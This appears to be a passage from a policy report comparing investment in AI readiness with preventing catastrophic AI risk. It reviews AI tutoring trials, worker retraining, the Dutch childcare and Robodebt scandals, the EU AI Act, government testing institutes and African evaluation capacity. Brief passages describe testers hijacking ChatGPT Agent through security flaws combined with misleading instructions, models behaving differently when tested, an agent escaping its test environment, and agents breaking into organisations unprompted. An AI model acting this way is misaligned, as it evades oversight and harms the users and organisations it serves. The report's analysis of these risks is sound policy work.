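Stronger pupils benefited more. Google and Fab AI estimated that a pupil who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, while one who started equally far below average would gain only about 0.06. In Nigeria, too, pupils with better earlier results and richer families gained more. Readiness advocates often argue on behalf of people who are falling behind, but the pupils who were behind gained least in both trials.

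### What $48 a pupil buys

The Nigerian pilot cost about $48 per pupil. De Simone and colleagues estimate that each additional pupil would cost $9, and that a full school year of the programme would cost $124 per pupil. They calculate that the English gain equals about a year and a half of ordinary schooling. This figure is large partly because pupils there gain little in a normal year, which the conversion implies is only about 0.16 standard deviations.

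They also convert the gain into future wages and conclude that each dollar would return between $161 and $260. Spending $100 million would reach about two million pupils and, at the lower figure, return $16 billion, more than fifty times the benefit assumed in the break-even test. Prevention would then look like a poor use of the money unless it could cut a 1% risk by a sixth.

However, the calculation assumes that a gain measured after six weeks will raise pay for 40 years. It also uses wage data from Kenya, because the researchers had none for Nigeria. The next table shows how the break-even point changes if only part of the benefit lasts, again with a loss of $10 trillion and a 1% chance of catastrophe.

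| Share of the estimated benefit that lasts | Benefit from $100 million | Share of the risk that prevention must remove |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $16 billion | 16% |
| A tenth | $1.6 billion | 1.6% |
| A fiftieth | $0.32 billion | 0.32% |

Even if 98% of the benefit disappeared, the programme would still do as well as the hypothetical one. But most of the benefit comes from better English, which would be worth having regardless of AI, so the trial is stronger evidence for cheap tutoring than for the claim that tutoring prepares a country for AI.

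### When chatbots reduce learning

An experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high school students in Turkey shows how much the effects of AI assistance depend on its design. Over four sessions of mathematics practice, one group used ordinary GPT-4, another used a version that gave teacher-prepared hints without revealing the answer, and a third had no AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the group with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than the group without AI, and the group with hints solved 127% more. On a later test without AI, the students who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. Contractor and Reyes, who give the sample as 839 students, put the effect on test scores at −0.19 standard deviations for ordinary GPT-4 and −0.01 for the version with hints.

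The safeguards prevented the harm, but a 127% improvement during practice produced no extra learning. A ministry that judged the two tools by pupils' classwork would have approved both.

*LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated review of AI in mathematics teaching, averages 24 results from the Turkish experiment and gets an effect of 0.03, which is close to zero. Averaging obscures the difference between a tool that did harm and one that didn't.

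The most worrying evidence about unsupervised use comes from an observational study in China, not a trial. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary pupils in one county over 30 months, comparing pupils' scores before and after they started using AI with those of pupils who never used it. After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and homework took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college fell by about as much, though the full loss took about two years to appear.

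Pupils chose when to start using AI, so some may have started when they were already losing interest in school and would have done worse anyway. Pupils also reported most of the adoption dates themselves, in June 2025, although teachers told them to check when they had registered. The estimated loss in monthly exams is 1.4 standard deviations, about seven times the loss in Turkey. Strömberg and colleagues say it would be about half as large on the scale most studies use, which is still very large.

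The result is more believable because the losses were concentrated among the 81% of AI users who finished their homework unusually fast, as if the chatbot had done it. Users who spent as long on homework as other pupils scored about as well on exams.

In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, a writer whose team funds trials of AI tools asks whether researchers are overlooking the larger effect of ordinary chatbots. A ministry can test a carefully designed tutor with a few thousand pupils while millions use ordinary chatbots at home. If those chatbots reduce learning as much as the Chinese study suggests, a small gain from official lessons would not offset the loss.

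### Newer trials of 2026

Contractor and Reyes tested the kind of chatbot students already use. At Middlebury College in the United States, 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT or other AI tools. Immediately afterwards, all took a test without AI, and the students who had been allowed AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead, though that result is less certain. Some students broke the test rules, more of them in the group allowed AI, which may account for about a fifth of the immediate gain.

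How students used AI also seemed to matter. Those who had ChatGPT write for them submitted much better essays, but had lost the advantage a week later, when they wrote without it. This group was only 9% of those who used AI, probably about seven people, so the finding would be weak on its own, but other experiments point the same way.

University students may learn more when their teachers design the AI tools themselves. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly in supervised paper exams, where students could not use AI. The plausible range is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59.

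*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a similar gain of 0.33 from Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science exams, compared with ordinary revision. Only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test took the last, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group, so the result could be biased in the same way as the Nigerian one.

*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, a US graduate school admissions test. It found that students learned equally well from both, in the sense that the difference was reliably smaller than 0.25 standard deviations. That limit is nearly as large as the whole effect in Sierra Leone, so one kind of tutor could still be noticeably better.

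Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier trials that compared students who used AI with students who didn't, and tested them all without it. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, somewhat below the 0.29 typical of structured human tutoring. This average depends on the quality of the underlying studies, and 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* reports that a journal withdrew an earlier review that had claimed ChatGPT improved learning. Still, a gain of 0.19 would be a good result for an education programme, and a ministry could reasonably expect something like it from a well-designed AI tutor that pupils actually use.

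### Does AI literacy make people more careful?

An AI tutor can help someone learn English without teaching them to check a chatbot's answers. Advocates of AI readiness promise both, but there is much less evidence on whether people learn to check.

Contractor and Reyes summarise six experiments that tried to change how students use the same AI tool. In four, students learned more when the researchers steered them towards explanations and their own effort. The two that relied on written advice had different results. One found a gain of 0.22 standard deviations. In the other, 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto, and those who received brief advice on using ChatGPT pasted fewer questions into it but did no better in the exam. In a much smaller experiment with 95 undergraduates, those given a structured sequence of prompts did 0.78 better than students who used AI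 without it. Telling people to use AI well may be less effective than giving them a routine to follow.

The exams in these experiments tested what students had learned about a subject, not whether they noticed a chatbot's mistakes. The Nigerian programme came closer to addressing this, because its first session warned pupils about invented answers, bias and over-reliance. Pupils then did better on questions about AI, but a pupil can know that chatbots invent facts and still be fooled by one. A better test would give people a mix of correct and incorrect AI answers and count how many errors they caught.

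People also misjudge how much AI helps them. At Middlebury, students who hadn't been allowed AI thought it would have raised their scores a week later by 25.5 percentage points, when the real effect was 3.9. Those who had been allowed it guessed 3.0. Contractor and Reyes also cite a trial in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, though tools have improved greatly since that trial, in early 2025. The Middlebury result suggests that having access to a tool during a task can correct some of people's overconfidence about how much it helps them, but the students who had been allowed AI still guessed that it had raised other people's scores by 11.2 points.

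Using a chatbot to learn about AI may reduce how much students remember. *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026), a blog post about Barcaui's trial in Brazil, describes business students who studied AI concepts with unrestricted access to ChatGPT. On a memory test 45 days later, they scored 11 percentage points lower than students who had studied without it. The post defends the trial but warns against applying the result to other subjects, students or ways of using AI. The result is still a reason for a ministry planning an AI literacy course to test pupils some weeks after the course ends.

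### Retraining adults

For adults, the best evidence on AI and retraining comes from administrative records. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues studied 1.9 million courses of job training that the US government funded between 2012 and 2024. They compared trainees with similar people who went to the same employment services but received only help finding a job. Among trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI, the most common previous jobs were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

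Workers from AI-exposed occupations gained about $1,000 a quarter from training before 2020 and about $3,000 a quarter, or $12,000 a year, by 2022–2024. They gained mainly by moving into work less exposed to AI, and less from courses in skills that complement AI. In an earlier version of the study, Lahey, Hyman and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who aimed for AI-intensive jobs gained 29% less than exposed workers who took more general training. They estimated that in 25 to 40% of occupations, workers earned more after moving into more AI-intensive work.

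These results are better evidence for retraining people out of exposed jobs than for teaching everyone to work with AI. They also depend on workers having less-exposed jobs to move into. If AI spreads to those jobs too, as people who fear rapid progress expect, the same courses could raise earnings by much less.

People weren't randomly assigned to these courses, so those who took them may have been more determined than those who only wanted help finding a job, and researchers can't fully measure determination. The earlier version also found that the gains came mostly from recent years, when employers were short of workers, so a training certificate might count for less in a recession.

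Before chatbots, American researchers ran randomised trials of sectoral training, which prepares people on low incomes for jobs in an industry where employers are hiring. Some programmes, including ones in the WorkAdvance trial, raised earnings for years, though results varied between providers. These trials show that training can work when it leads to actual vacancies, but not which vacancies will remain as AI improves.

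AI assistance can also affect what people learn on the job. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. In another study, programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored worse on a later test taken without AI. These results add to the concern about young people entering exposed occupations, because the junior staff who most need to learn might learn least from working with AI.

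### Training officials

Reporting rules for AI companies will work only if governments have officials who can judge evidence. One trial suggests that training can help. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, 2022), a lottery decided which Pakistani deputy ministers took a course in econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to work out what causes what. The course drew on the textbook *Mastering 'Metrics*.

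The trained officials did 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations better in national exams on research methods and public policy. They reported valuing quantitative evidence 1.32 standard deviations more, and they commissioned 300% more randomised trials. These effects are much larger than those in schools, partly because the exams were close to what the course taught. The commissioning figure is more impressive because it measures what the officials did at work.

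Researchers also checked whether learning economics made the officials less public-spirited. According to a World Bank blog post, those on the econometrics course were no less likely than other trainees to choose a trip to an orphanage or a poor school over a presentation by senior civil servants. Six months after the training, the researchers gave the trainees a policy decision and asked how much they would pay for evidence about it.

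Officials are also cheap to train because there are so few of them. If a country had 500 officials who needed to understand AI audits, and a good course cost $10,000 per person, training them all would cost $5 million, or 5% of the ministry's hypothetical $100 million. Money may not be the main obstacle to the part of readiness that overlaps most with preventing catastrophe.

But the Pakistani course didn't cover AI. Econometrics would help an official notice that a company's safety study had no comparison group, but it wouldn't help them recognise that a model had behaved differently because it was being tested. A course on AI audits may not have the same effect, because the material is newer and good teachers are scarce.

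Governments can also struggle to run such programmes, even as pilots. Asad, Habib and colleagues (2025) designed an education pilot with the education department of Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province and ran it inside the department, an approach many experts recommend because it should make a programme easier to expand. The department's procedures limited the trial's design, and the programme was never properly implemented.

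### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's national AI Leap programme wasn't set up as a randomised trial. Its target of 20,000 students is more than six times the number in the Nigerian and Sierra Leonean trials combined, but reaching that target wouldn't show whether the students learned more or became better at judging AI's output.

If Estonia also tested its students before and after a year of AI Leap, it would need a comparison group to tell how much of any improvement came from AI. At Middlebury, students allowed to use AI improved from about 30% correct to about 63% during a single session. But students without AI improved from 31% to 56%, so AI was responsible for only about 7 of the 33 percentage points.

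A before-and-after comparison could also make a good programme look bad. If chatbots were leading students everywhere to spend less time on homework, Estonian scores might fall even though the programme was keeping them from falling further.

Estonia could still learn a good deal from AI Leap. If it added more schools in random order, those still waiting would serve as a comparison group, and no school would be left out permanently. It could also compare schools that trained their teachers thoroughly with schools that did little training, though the keenest schools would probably have done better anyway.

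### From short pilots to lasting protection

The trials measured learning soon after the teaching ended. The Nigerian trial tested pupils at the end of six weeks, the Middlebury trial after one week and the Brazilian trial after 45 days. A ministry that wants a workforce able to use AI in ten years needs to know how much of the effect remains after one or two years. The Chinese study suggests that harm can take that long to fully appear, so a short trial may miss much of the harm and part of the benefit.

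The AI tools also changed faster than researchers could publish. The Nigerian pupils used GPT-4, and in Sierra Leone Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro before the trial finished. Google and Fab AI defend this as realistic, since any school would use the latest version, but it makes it harder to tell exactly what worked. Better models may make better tutors, but they are also better at doing pupils' homework. In the Chinese data, the loss after five months of AI use shrank from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025, which might mean that pupils or teachers were adapting.

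Effects usually shrink when governments expand a programme, as De Simone and colleagues acknowledge. Their pilot enrolled volunteers in schools that already had computer labs, so a national version would have to equip schools without labs and engage pupils who had not volunteered.

Use could also fall sharply. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes completed the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. This surprised Google and Fab AI, because voluntary use of new educational tools often stays around 5%. Pupils who completed the 12 hours gained 0.38 standard deviations. If only 5% of a country's pupils did so and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be about 0.02 standard deviations.

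None of these trials measured whether training reduced harm from AI. They measured exam marks, earnings and officials' demand for evidence, but not frauds prevented, errors caught or attacks stopped. A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biology measured the danger, but not whether any kind of readiness reduces it.

Some harms are common enough for a trial to test whether training reduces them. A health ministry could randomly choose which hospitals take a course on AI-written scam emails, send every hospital realistic fake ones six months later, and count how many employees gave away a password. That would show whether this kind of training makes hospitals harder to attack, but not whether training helps against an AI system that its own developer can't control, because such cases are too rare to measure by counting incidents in a trial.

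## How governments with strong and weak capacity have handled AI

Most of the evidence about institutions comes from case studies, because researchers can't randomly assign countries competent or incompetent governments. Two of the best-documented failures happened in the Netherlands and Australia, which both had professional civil services, good records and independent courts. People who put AI readiness first often expect such cases to show instead that officials harm the public because they lack training or staff.

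### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials then checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model considered whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, which made foreign parents more likely to face a check. The officials could not see why the model had selected an application.

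The repayment rule then caused most of the harm. Under the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, parents who could not account for a small part of their costs lost the whole year's benefit. For example, a hypothetical family might have childcare costs of €10,000 and a benefit covering 80% of them. If the family could prove only €9,900, a proportionate correction would be €80, but the authority could demand all €8,000.

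It pursued tens of thousands of parents in this way, often for tens of thousands of euros, and treated many of them as fraudsters. Some lost their homes or jobs. Child protection services took more than a thousand children from affected families into care, though nobody has established how many of these cases the debts caused.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the next month. The committee blamed ministers and officials for putting fighting fraud above fairness. It also blamed parliament for passing a law that made no exception for hardship, and the administrative courts for upholding a harsh reading of that law for years. The highest administrative court did not abandon that reading until October 2019.

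Training in AI might have led an official to ask why the model flagged a file, or to object to its use of citizenship. That would have changed which parents the authority checked, but a parent with a missing receipt would still have owed the whole sum. The authority also had people who understood the problem. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits service, wrote that the service had acted wrongly in a group of these cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

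### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency pays benefits every fortnight and reduces them when the recipient earns money, but the tax office's earnings figures cover whole years. From 2015 the agency ran a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, that divided a person's annual earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the average as what they had earned in each one unless they proved otherwise.

Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and draws benefits for the other 13 fortnights while earning nothing. Their annual income of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the system uses that average to calculate an overpayment of $200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. It then raises a debt of $2,600, although the person owes nothing.

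Recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. The agency went from about 20,000 such reviews a year to sending about 20,000 letters a week at the scheme's height. A Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. A royal commission later heard from the families of young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them.

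Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led that inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, but the proposal sent to cabinet in 2015 said that no change was needed. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible at the time, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. She also found that officials had misled the ombudsman. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled several of the debts unlawful. The department continued the scheme and did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question.

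Robodebt used division rather than machine learning, so it is direct evidence about governments that automate decisions and only indirect evidence about AI. A course on the limits of chatbots would have been irrelevant to its problems.

### Whether skills were missing, or law and political will

In both the Netherlands and Australia, competent people saw the problem and told their superiors. Neither government was required to act on the warning, and both had a political reason not to. Dutch ministers had promised to be tough after a scandal about organised benefit fraud, and Australian ministers had counted on savings of more than A$1 billion.

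Capacity did matter in other ways. The Australian savings came largely from removing the staff who used to look into discrepancies before the agency claimed a debt. With enough investigators to ask employers for payslips, the agency would have found that many of the debts did not exist. An ombudsman with his own data specialists could have tested the department's account instead of relying on it. The Dutch data protection authority took until 2020, seven years after the model came into use, to conclude that the use of nationality was unlawful. A larger regulator might have reached that conclusion sooner.

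These are gaps in the bodies that check the government. The agencies that ran the systems were, if anything, too capable. Robodebt depended on the state's ability to match tax records with welfare records, send thousands of letters a week and collect the money. This is a problem for readiness scores that reward governments for scaling up digital services, because Robodebt was a digital service that scaled up very quickly.

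A ministry that wanted to avoid a similar scandal would do better to fund independent auditors, free legal help with appeals and protection for officials who report wrongdoing than AI literacy courses for caseworkers. Some of that spending would also help with future risks. Both the forecasters and the sceptics who met in July 2025 wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers in AI companies. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe is in much the same position as Palmen was, and similar legal arrangements could make superiors answer the engineer's warning.

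### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, provides some of the legal protection that Dutch parents lacked. It classes AI systems that public bodies use to grant, cut or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk. Developers must document how these systems work, examine their data for bias and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must also assess a system's effect on people's rights before using it.

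These rules help only if someone enforces them. The Act required each member state to name its enforcing authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the date. The European bodies that write technical standards were also late, so companies did not know exactly what they would have to show. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under the original text, public authorities already had until 2030 to bring their older systems into line.

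The European Commission cited late standards and missing authorities when it proposed the delay, but it was also under pressure to cut regulation generally, and in July 2025 executives of large European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had publicly asked for a two-year pause. The delay is therefore not a clear case of rules outrunning capacity, because a government that wanted a delay anyway would find missing capacity a convenient reason. It is also hard to know whether member states would have built any capacity without the deadline they missed.

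The Act also contains a duty that resembles a readiness measure. Since February 2025, organisations that develop or use AI have had to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of AI literacy. The duty was weak from the start, because the Act did not define a sufficient level and set no specific fine for ignoring it. Nine months after it began to apply, the Commission proposed in its draft of the Omnibus to lift the duty from organisations and ask member states and the Commission to encourage literacy instead. Companies had complained about the burden on small firms. If the EU struggles to sustain even a vague training duty, a government that plans to finish building readiness before doing anything else may wait a long time.

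Enforcement went faster for the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission oversees them directly through its AI Office, which it set up in 2024 with plans for about 140 staff in five units. One unit dealt with safety and another with regulation, while the rest mainly promoted research and use, so the office was already working on both sides of the readiness dispute. The developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. It sent its first binding requests for information that month. A developer that refuses to answer, or answers falsely, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

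Europe began enforcing its rules on the most advanced models before its rules on benefits systems, although benefits systems had already caused harm. This was largely because only a few companies make the most advanced models, so one team in Brussels can write to all of them, while benefits systems, recruitment software and credit scoring need inspectors in 27 countries. If the Commission had insisted on finishing that work before starting on the most advanced models, it would have left its quickest tool unused until at least the end of 2027.

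The requests show that the AI Office can start the process on time. Judging the replies will be harder and will depend more on its staffing.

### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States set up bodies to test advanced AI models without first writing a law. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak announced in 2023. By its own account, it had about £66 million a year in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies and universities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US federal standards agency, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024 Congress allowed it up to $10 million, about an eighth of the British sum.

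Neither government gave its institute the legal power to demand a model or stop a release. Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements with developers, who decide how much access to give and for how long. The British institute has still done a lot of testing. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, notes in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) that the institute's first trends report, published in December 2025, brought together research on more than 30 frontier systems.

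OpenAI described in September 2025 how CAISI and its British counterpart had influenced its decisions. CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its user. By combining these flaws with instructions designed to mislead the AI, an attacker could take control of the session and impersonate the user on other sites about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British testers sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against helping with biological weapons, and some of these led to changes. OpenAI benefits from appearing cooperative, and its own engineers or other outside testers might have found the same problems later. But the CAISI example is specific and concerns a product the public was already using.

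These institutes contribute to AI readiness as well as to work on future risks. They give governments staff who can examine an AI system and tell a minister what it does, and most governments could not hire such people at short notice. The flaws CAISI found were already exposing people's accounts in 2025. Knowing how to trick an agent into misbehaving is useful for testing both agents that book flights and agents that help run a power grid.

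The argument for counting these institutes as work on future risks is based on what governments asked them to do. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias. Bias was one of the main problems with the Dutch model. Any competent member of the institute's staff could have spotted the citizenship variable within hours if given the model, but a public body with a flawed benefits system has no duty to hand it over.

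A finance ministry could therefore count the staff as readiness even though nobody checks the ministry's own algorithms. Widening the mandate would cost little compared with building a second institute, but it would take scarce testers away from advanced models. It also would not have saved the Dutch parents from the repayment rule.

### Who tests AI in Africa

African governments have far less of this kind of capacity. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found no dedicated AI safety institute anywhere on the continent as of August 2025. It also cites an international index that looked for work on AI safety, accuracy and reliability in 41 African countries between late 2021 and late 2023 and found some in only 11. Only Kenya had evidence of all three kinds of work the index looked for, which were government policies, government action and work by organisations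 outside government. The index figures are old and cover only documented activity, so a country might have improved since or done useful work that nobody published.

Iluobe and Selvan write that Morocco has emphasized the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country, but Morocco, unlike Kenya, does not belong to the international network of safety institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Kenya's institute had a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no public record showed that it had its own computing power.

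Eswatini launched a centre for AI safety and standards on 27 October 2026, but its testing laboratory is still a proposal, so the centre will not be able to test models for some time. allAfrica's *Eswatini, AICE Africa to Establish AI Safety Centre* reports that the centre will start by reorganising the national standards body's internal work, and that any certification service depends on tested methods, qualified staff and accreditation. That is a sensible order for one small organisation.

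Legal capacity is also uneven. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that about 13 African countries had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. The African Union's continental strategy does not bind its members. Critics whom Okolo and Raji cite warn against copying the EU's rules in countries with different social norms, economies and enforcement powers, and the EU's own delays strengthen that warning. But Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with cybersecurity or cybercrime laws, which regulators could use against some AI harms without waiting for a new act.

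More state capacity does not automatically protect people in Africa, just as it did not in Australia. Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. Because of the government's human rights record, activists fear the police will also use the cameras against government critics. Training the police to use the cameras better would increase that danger unless courts and regulators could also restrain the police.

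### Why tests designed elsewhere may not transfer

Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that it is risky for a government without testers to rely on British or American results. Developers and institutes mostly design and check their tests in Western settings, and the resulting "portability gap" can leave the ways AI could cause severe harm in Africa untested. They focus on frontier AI connected to scarce and interdependent infrastructure, where one failure can cause others. They count a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs a country 5% of its GDP. In a $10 billion economy that is $500 million, which a test designer in Washington might not consider severe.

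Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives wrong medical advice in 1% of cases and two clinics each ask it 1,000 questions. Each clinic receives ten wrong answers. In the first, doctors and pharmacists catch nine, so one patient gets the wrong treatment. In the second, one overworked nurse catches two, so eight patients get the wrong treatment. The model does eight times as much harm in the second clinic, although its test score is the same in both.

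The error rate may also be higher there. Models produce more harmful content in languages with little training data, according to research that Adan and colleagues cite. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* describes cases from a United Nations scientific panel in which machine translation rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". The panel found AI least predictable in settings with few resources. Safety tests of advanced models seldom include languages with little training data, so a model could pass them and still make such mistakes.

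The institutes' own network has run into this problem. In a joint test of AI agents in July 2025, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili. But the lead institutes ran the Kenyan tasks, according to the public reports, and the scoring tools were also theirs.

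Adan and colleagues call this a control gap and distinguish it from a capacity gap. An institute may help design a test and still be unable to run it, repeat it when the model changes, or decide what counts as harm. They looked at the part each of the ten members played in the network's three published exercises. Neither Kenya nor Canada, a rich country, had a record of running models in any of them, so poverty alone can't explain the division of work. The documents don't show whether either country chose its role.

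Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and found high independence in only two, a Ugandan speech recognition project and a South African study of how well models recognise sentiment in text. In both, Africans controlled the design as well as the computing resources or funding. The researchers acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, since they count the ability to run a test as part of independence.

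The projects show that some useful testing needs little computing power. One experiment in the Ugandan project needed about 20 hours on advanced chips. A Barcelona team tested AI on fetal scans from hospitals in five African countries with a single consumer graphics card, yet no African institution designed or analysed the study. The hospitals lacked expertise and a say in the work more than they lacked hardware. Thorough testing of the most advanced models needs more computing power, and Segun and colleagues name the shortage of it as a main obstacle. They put Africa's share of the world's supercomputers below 1%.

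Segun and colleagues propose a five-part plan that includes an African safety institute, a public literacy campaign and an early-warning system for AI-generated disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages. They do not ask governments to finish the literacy campaign before founding the institute. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, likewise want African expertise so that the region can deal with risks from advanced AI and take a larger part in international decisions about it.

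Trained people may leave. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top AI researchers move abroad for better pay and equipment. A country that trained 100 evaluators and lost the same share would keep 58, and it may lose its best. Funding a permanent institute where evaluators could work would make the training more worthwhile, which is a reason to fund both together.

A small group of researchers produced most of this African work. Abungu contributed to the papers led by Segun, Ireri and Wiaterek, and Okolo contributed to three of the works cited here. Adan and Wiaterek, who lead the study of control, also contributed to Segun's plan. Several of them work for organisations that would benefit from more spending on African evaluation. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be, though others could check the record of who ran which tests.

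### Chosen cases and missing counterfactuals

Researchers and journalists chose these cases because something went wrong or because good records existed. In the Netherlands and Australia, parents, pensioners' advocates, reporters, courts and official inquiries forced the facts into the open. A benefits agency in a country with weak courts and no free press could have made the same mistakes without the public finding out, so judging by scandals or counts of AI incidents may make weak states look safer than they are.

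The record of AI evaluation in Africa is also incomplete. Adan and colleagues started with more than 200 possible sources and kept 12 projects documented well enough to analyse, so they call their sample a mapping, not a census. It would miss informal testing inside a bank or ministry.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if better-trained Dutch officials had run the same model, so the closest comparisons are between periods within one country. Dutch courts stopped requiring full repayment in 2019 without any change in officials' AI skills, which supports the view that the law caused most of the harm. Australia's agency had income data and compliance staff before 2015 but raised debts on a much smaller scale until it automated the process. Neither comparison is conclusive, because political pressure and publicity changed at the same time.

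Judging the institutes' effect would require knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent without government testers. Judging the EU's approach would require knowing what would have happened if it had trained its inspectors before passing the law. Still, a single case can disprove a general claim. The AI Office's requests show that a government can begin to oversee advanced AI before it has built the rest of its capacity, and Robodebt shows that an experienced civil service can automate something unlawful. Neither case shows how often such things happen.

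### Using readiness assessments to decide what to build next

One way to avoid relying on chosen cases is to apply the same questions to many countries. The World Internet Conference did this in an assessment of 24 countries, published in November 2026 and based on public information up to the end of August. It defines governance readiness as how well prepared a country is for the risks of frontier AI, so under this definition readiness and work on future risks are the same thing. The assessors rated 22 indicators in six groups and counted how often a country had what they considered relatively stable arrangements.

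| Group of indicators | Share of ratings that were relatively stable | Weakest indicator, with number of countries rated relatively stable |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources, political will and ability to implement (7 of 24) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registers of AI systems, and auditing of their activity (6) |
| International cooperation and capacity building | 41% | Sharing risk information across borders and joint exercises (7) |
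| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting of incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Control over how AI systems are deployed (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Governance of data, supply chains and open-source AI (5) |

Two thirds of the countries could set and update standards, but fewer than a third had the resources and will to carry out their policies. Europe's experience with the AI Act fits that pattern. A country in this position would gain little from more rules until it hired people to apply the existing ones.

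The organisers propose using assessments like this to set priorities for building capacity in phases. They sort risks by urgency and by how widespread and reversible the consequences would be, rather than putting literacy and infrastructure in the first phase and advanced AI in the last. Fraud that spreads quickly but does limited damage each time calls for fast reporting and response. Slow changes in jobs and education call for monitoring over years. Where harm could be both fast and hard to reverse, they want tests and a way to shut the system down in place before deployment. A country could therefore be in an early phase on employment and still need a capable tester immediately.

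The assessment has weaknesses as a guide to spending. Its ratings come from public documents, so countries may score well for publishing plans, as they do in Oxford Insights' index. The organisers chose countries partly because information about them was available, and they warn against applying the results to others. Only three of the 24 countries, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, are in the lower-income groups. Their average overall score was about the same as that of the upper-middle-income countries, but India and Ethiopia differ so much that the average is a poor guide to either. The contributors included staff of large AI developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The organisers did not check whether countries with better ratings had suffered less harm.

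The assessment is more useful for showing a ministry which task nobody is doing. Eighteen of the 24 countries lacked stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. Such arrangements would be worth having even if superintelligence never came. One small office could receive both complaints about a benefits algorithm and reports of an AI agent that had escaped its test environment.

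## How speculative the future risks are

Some of the dangers that people would postpone in favour of AI readiness, often calling them speculative, have already occurred. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations, sometimes at the direction of attackers and sometimes without anyone telling them to. Other dangers have appeared only in tests, and the worst only in forecasts.

| Group | Examples | Best evidence | Main uncertainty |
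|---|---|---|---|
| Already observed | AI agents breaking into companies and infrastructure | Investigations by companies, researchers and cyber agencies | How often it happens and how much worse it could get |
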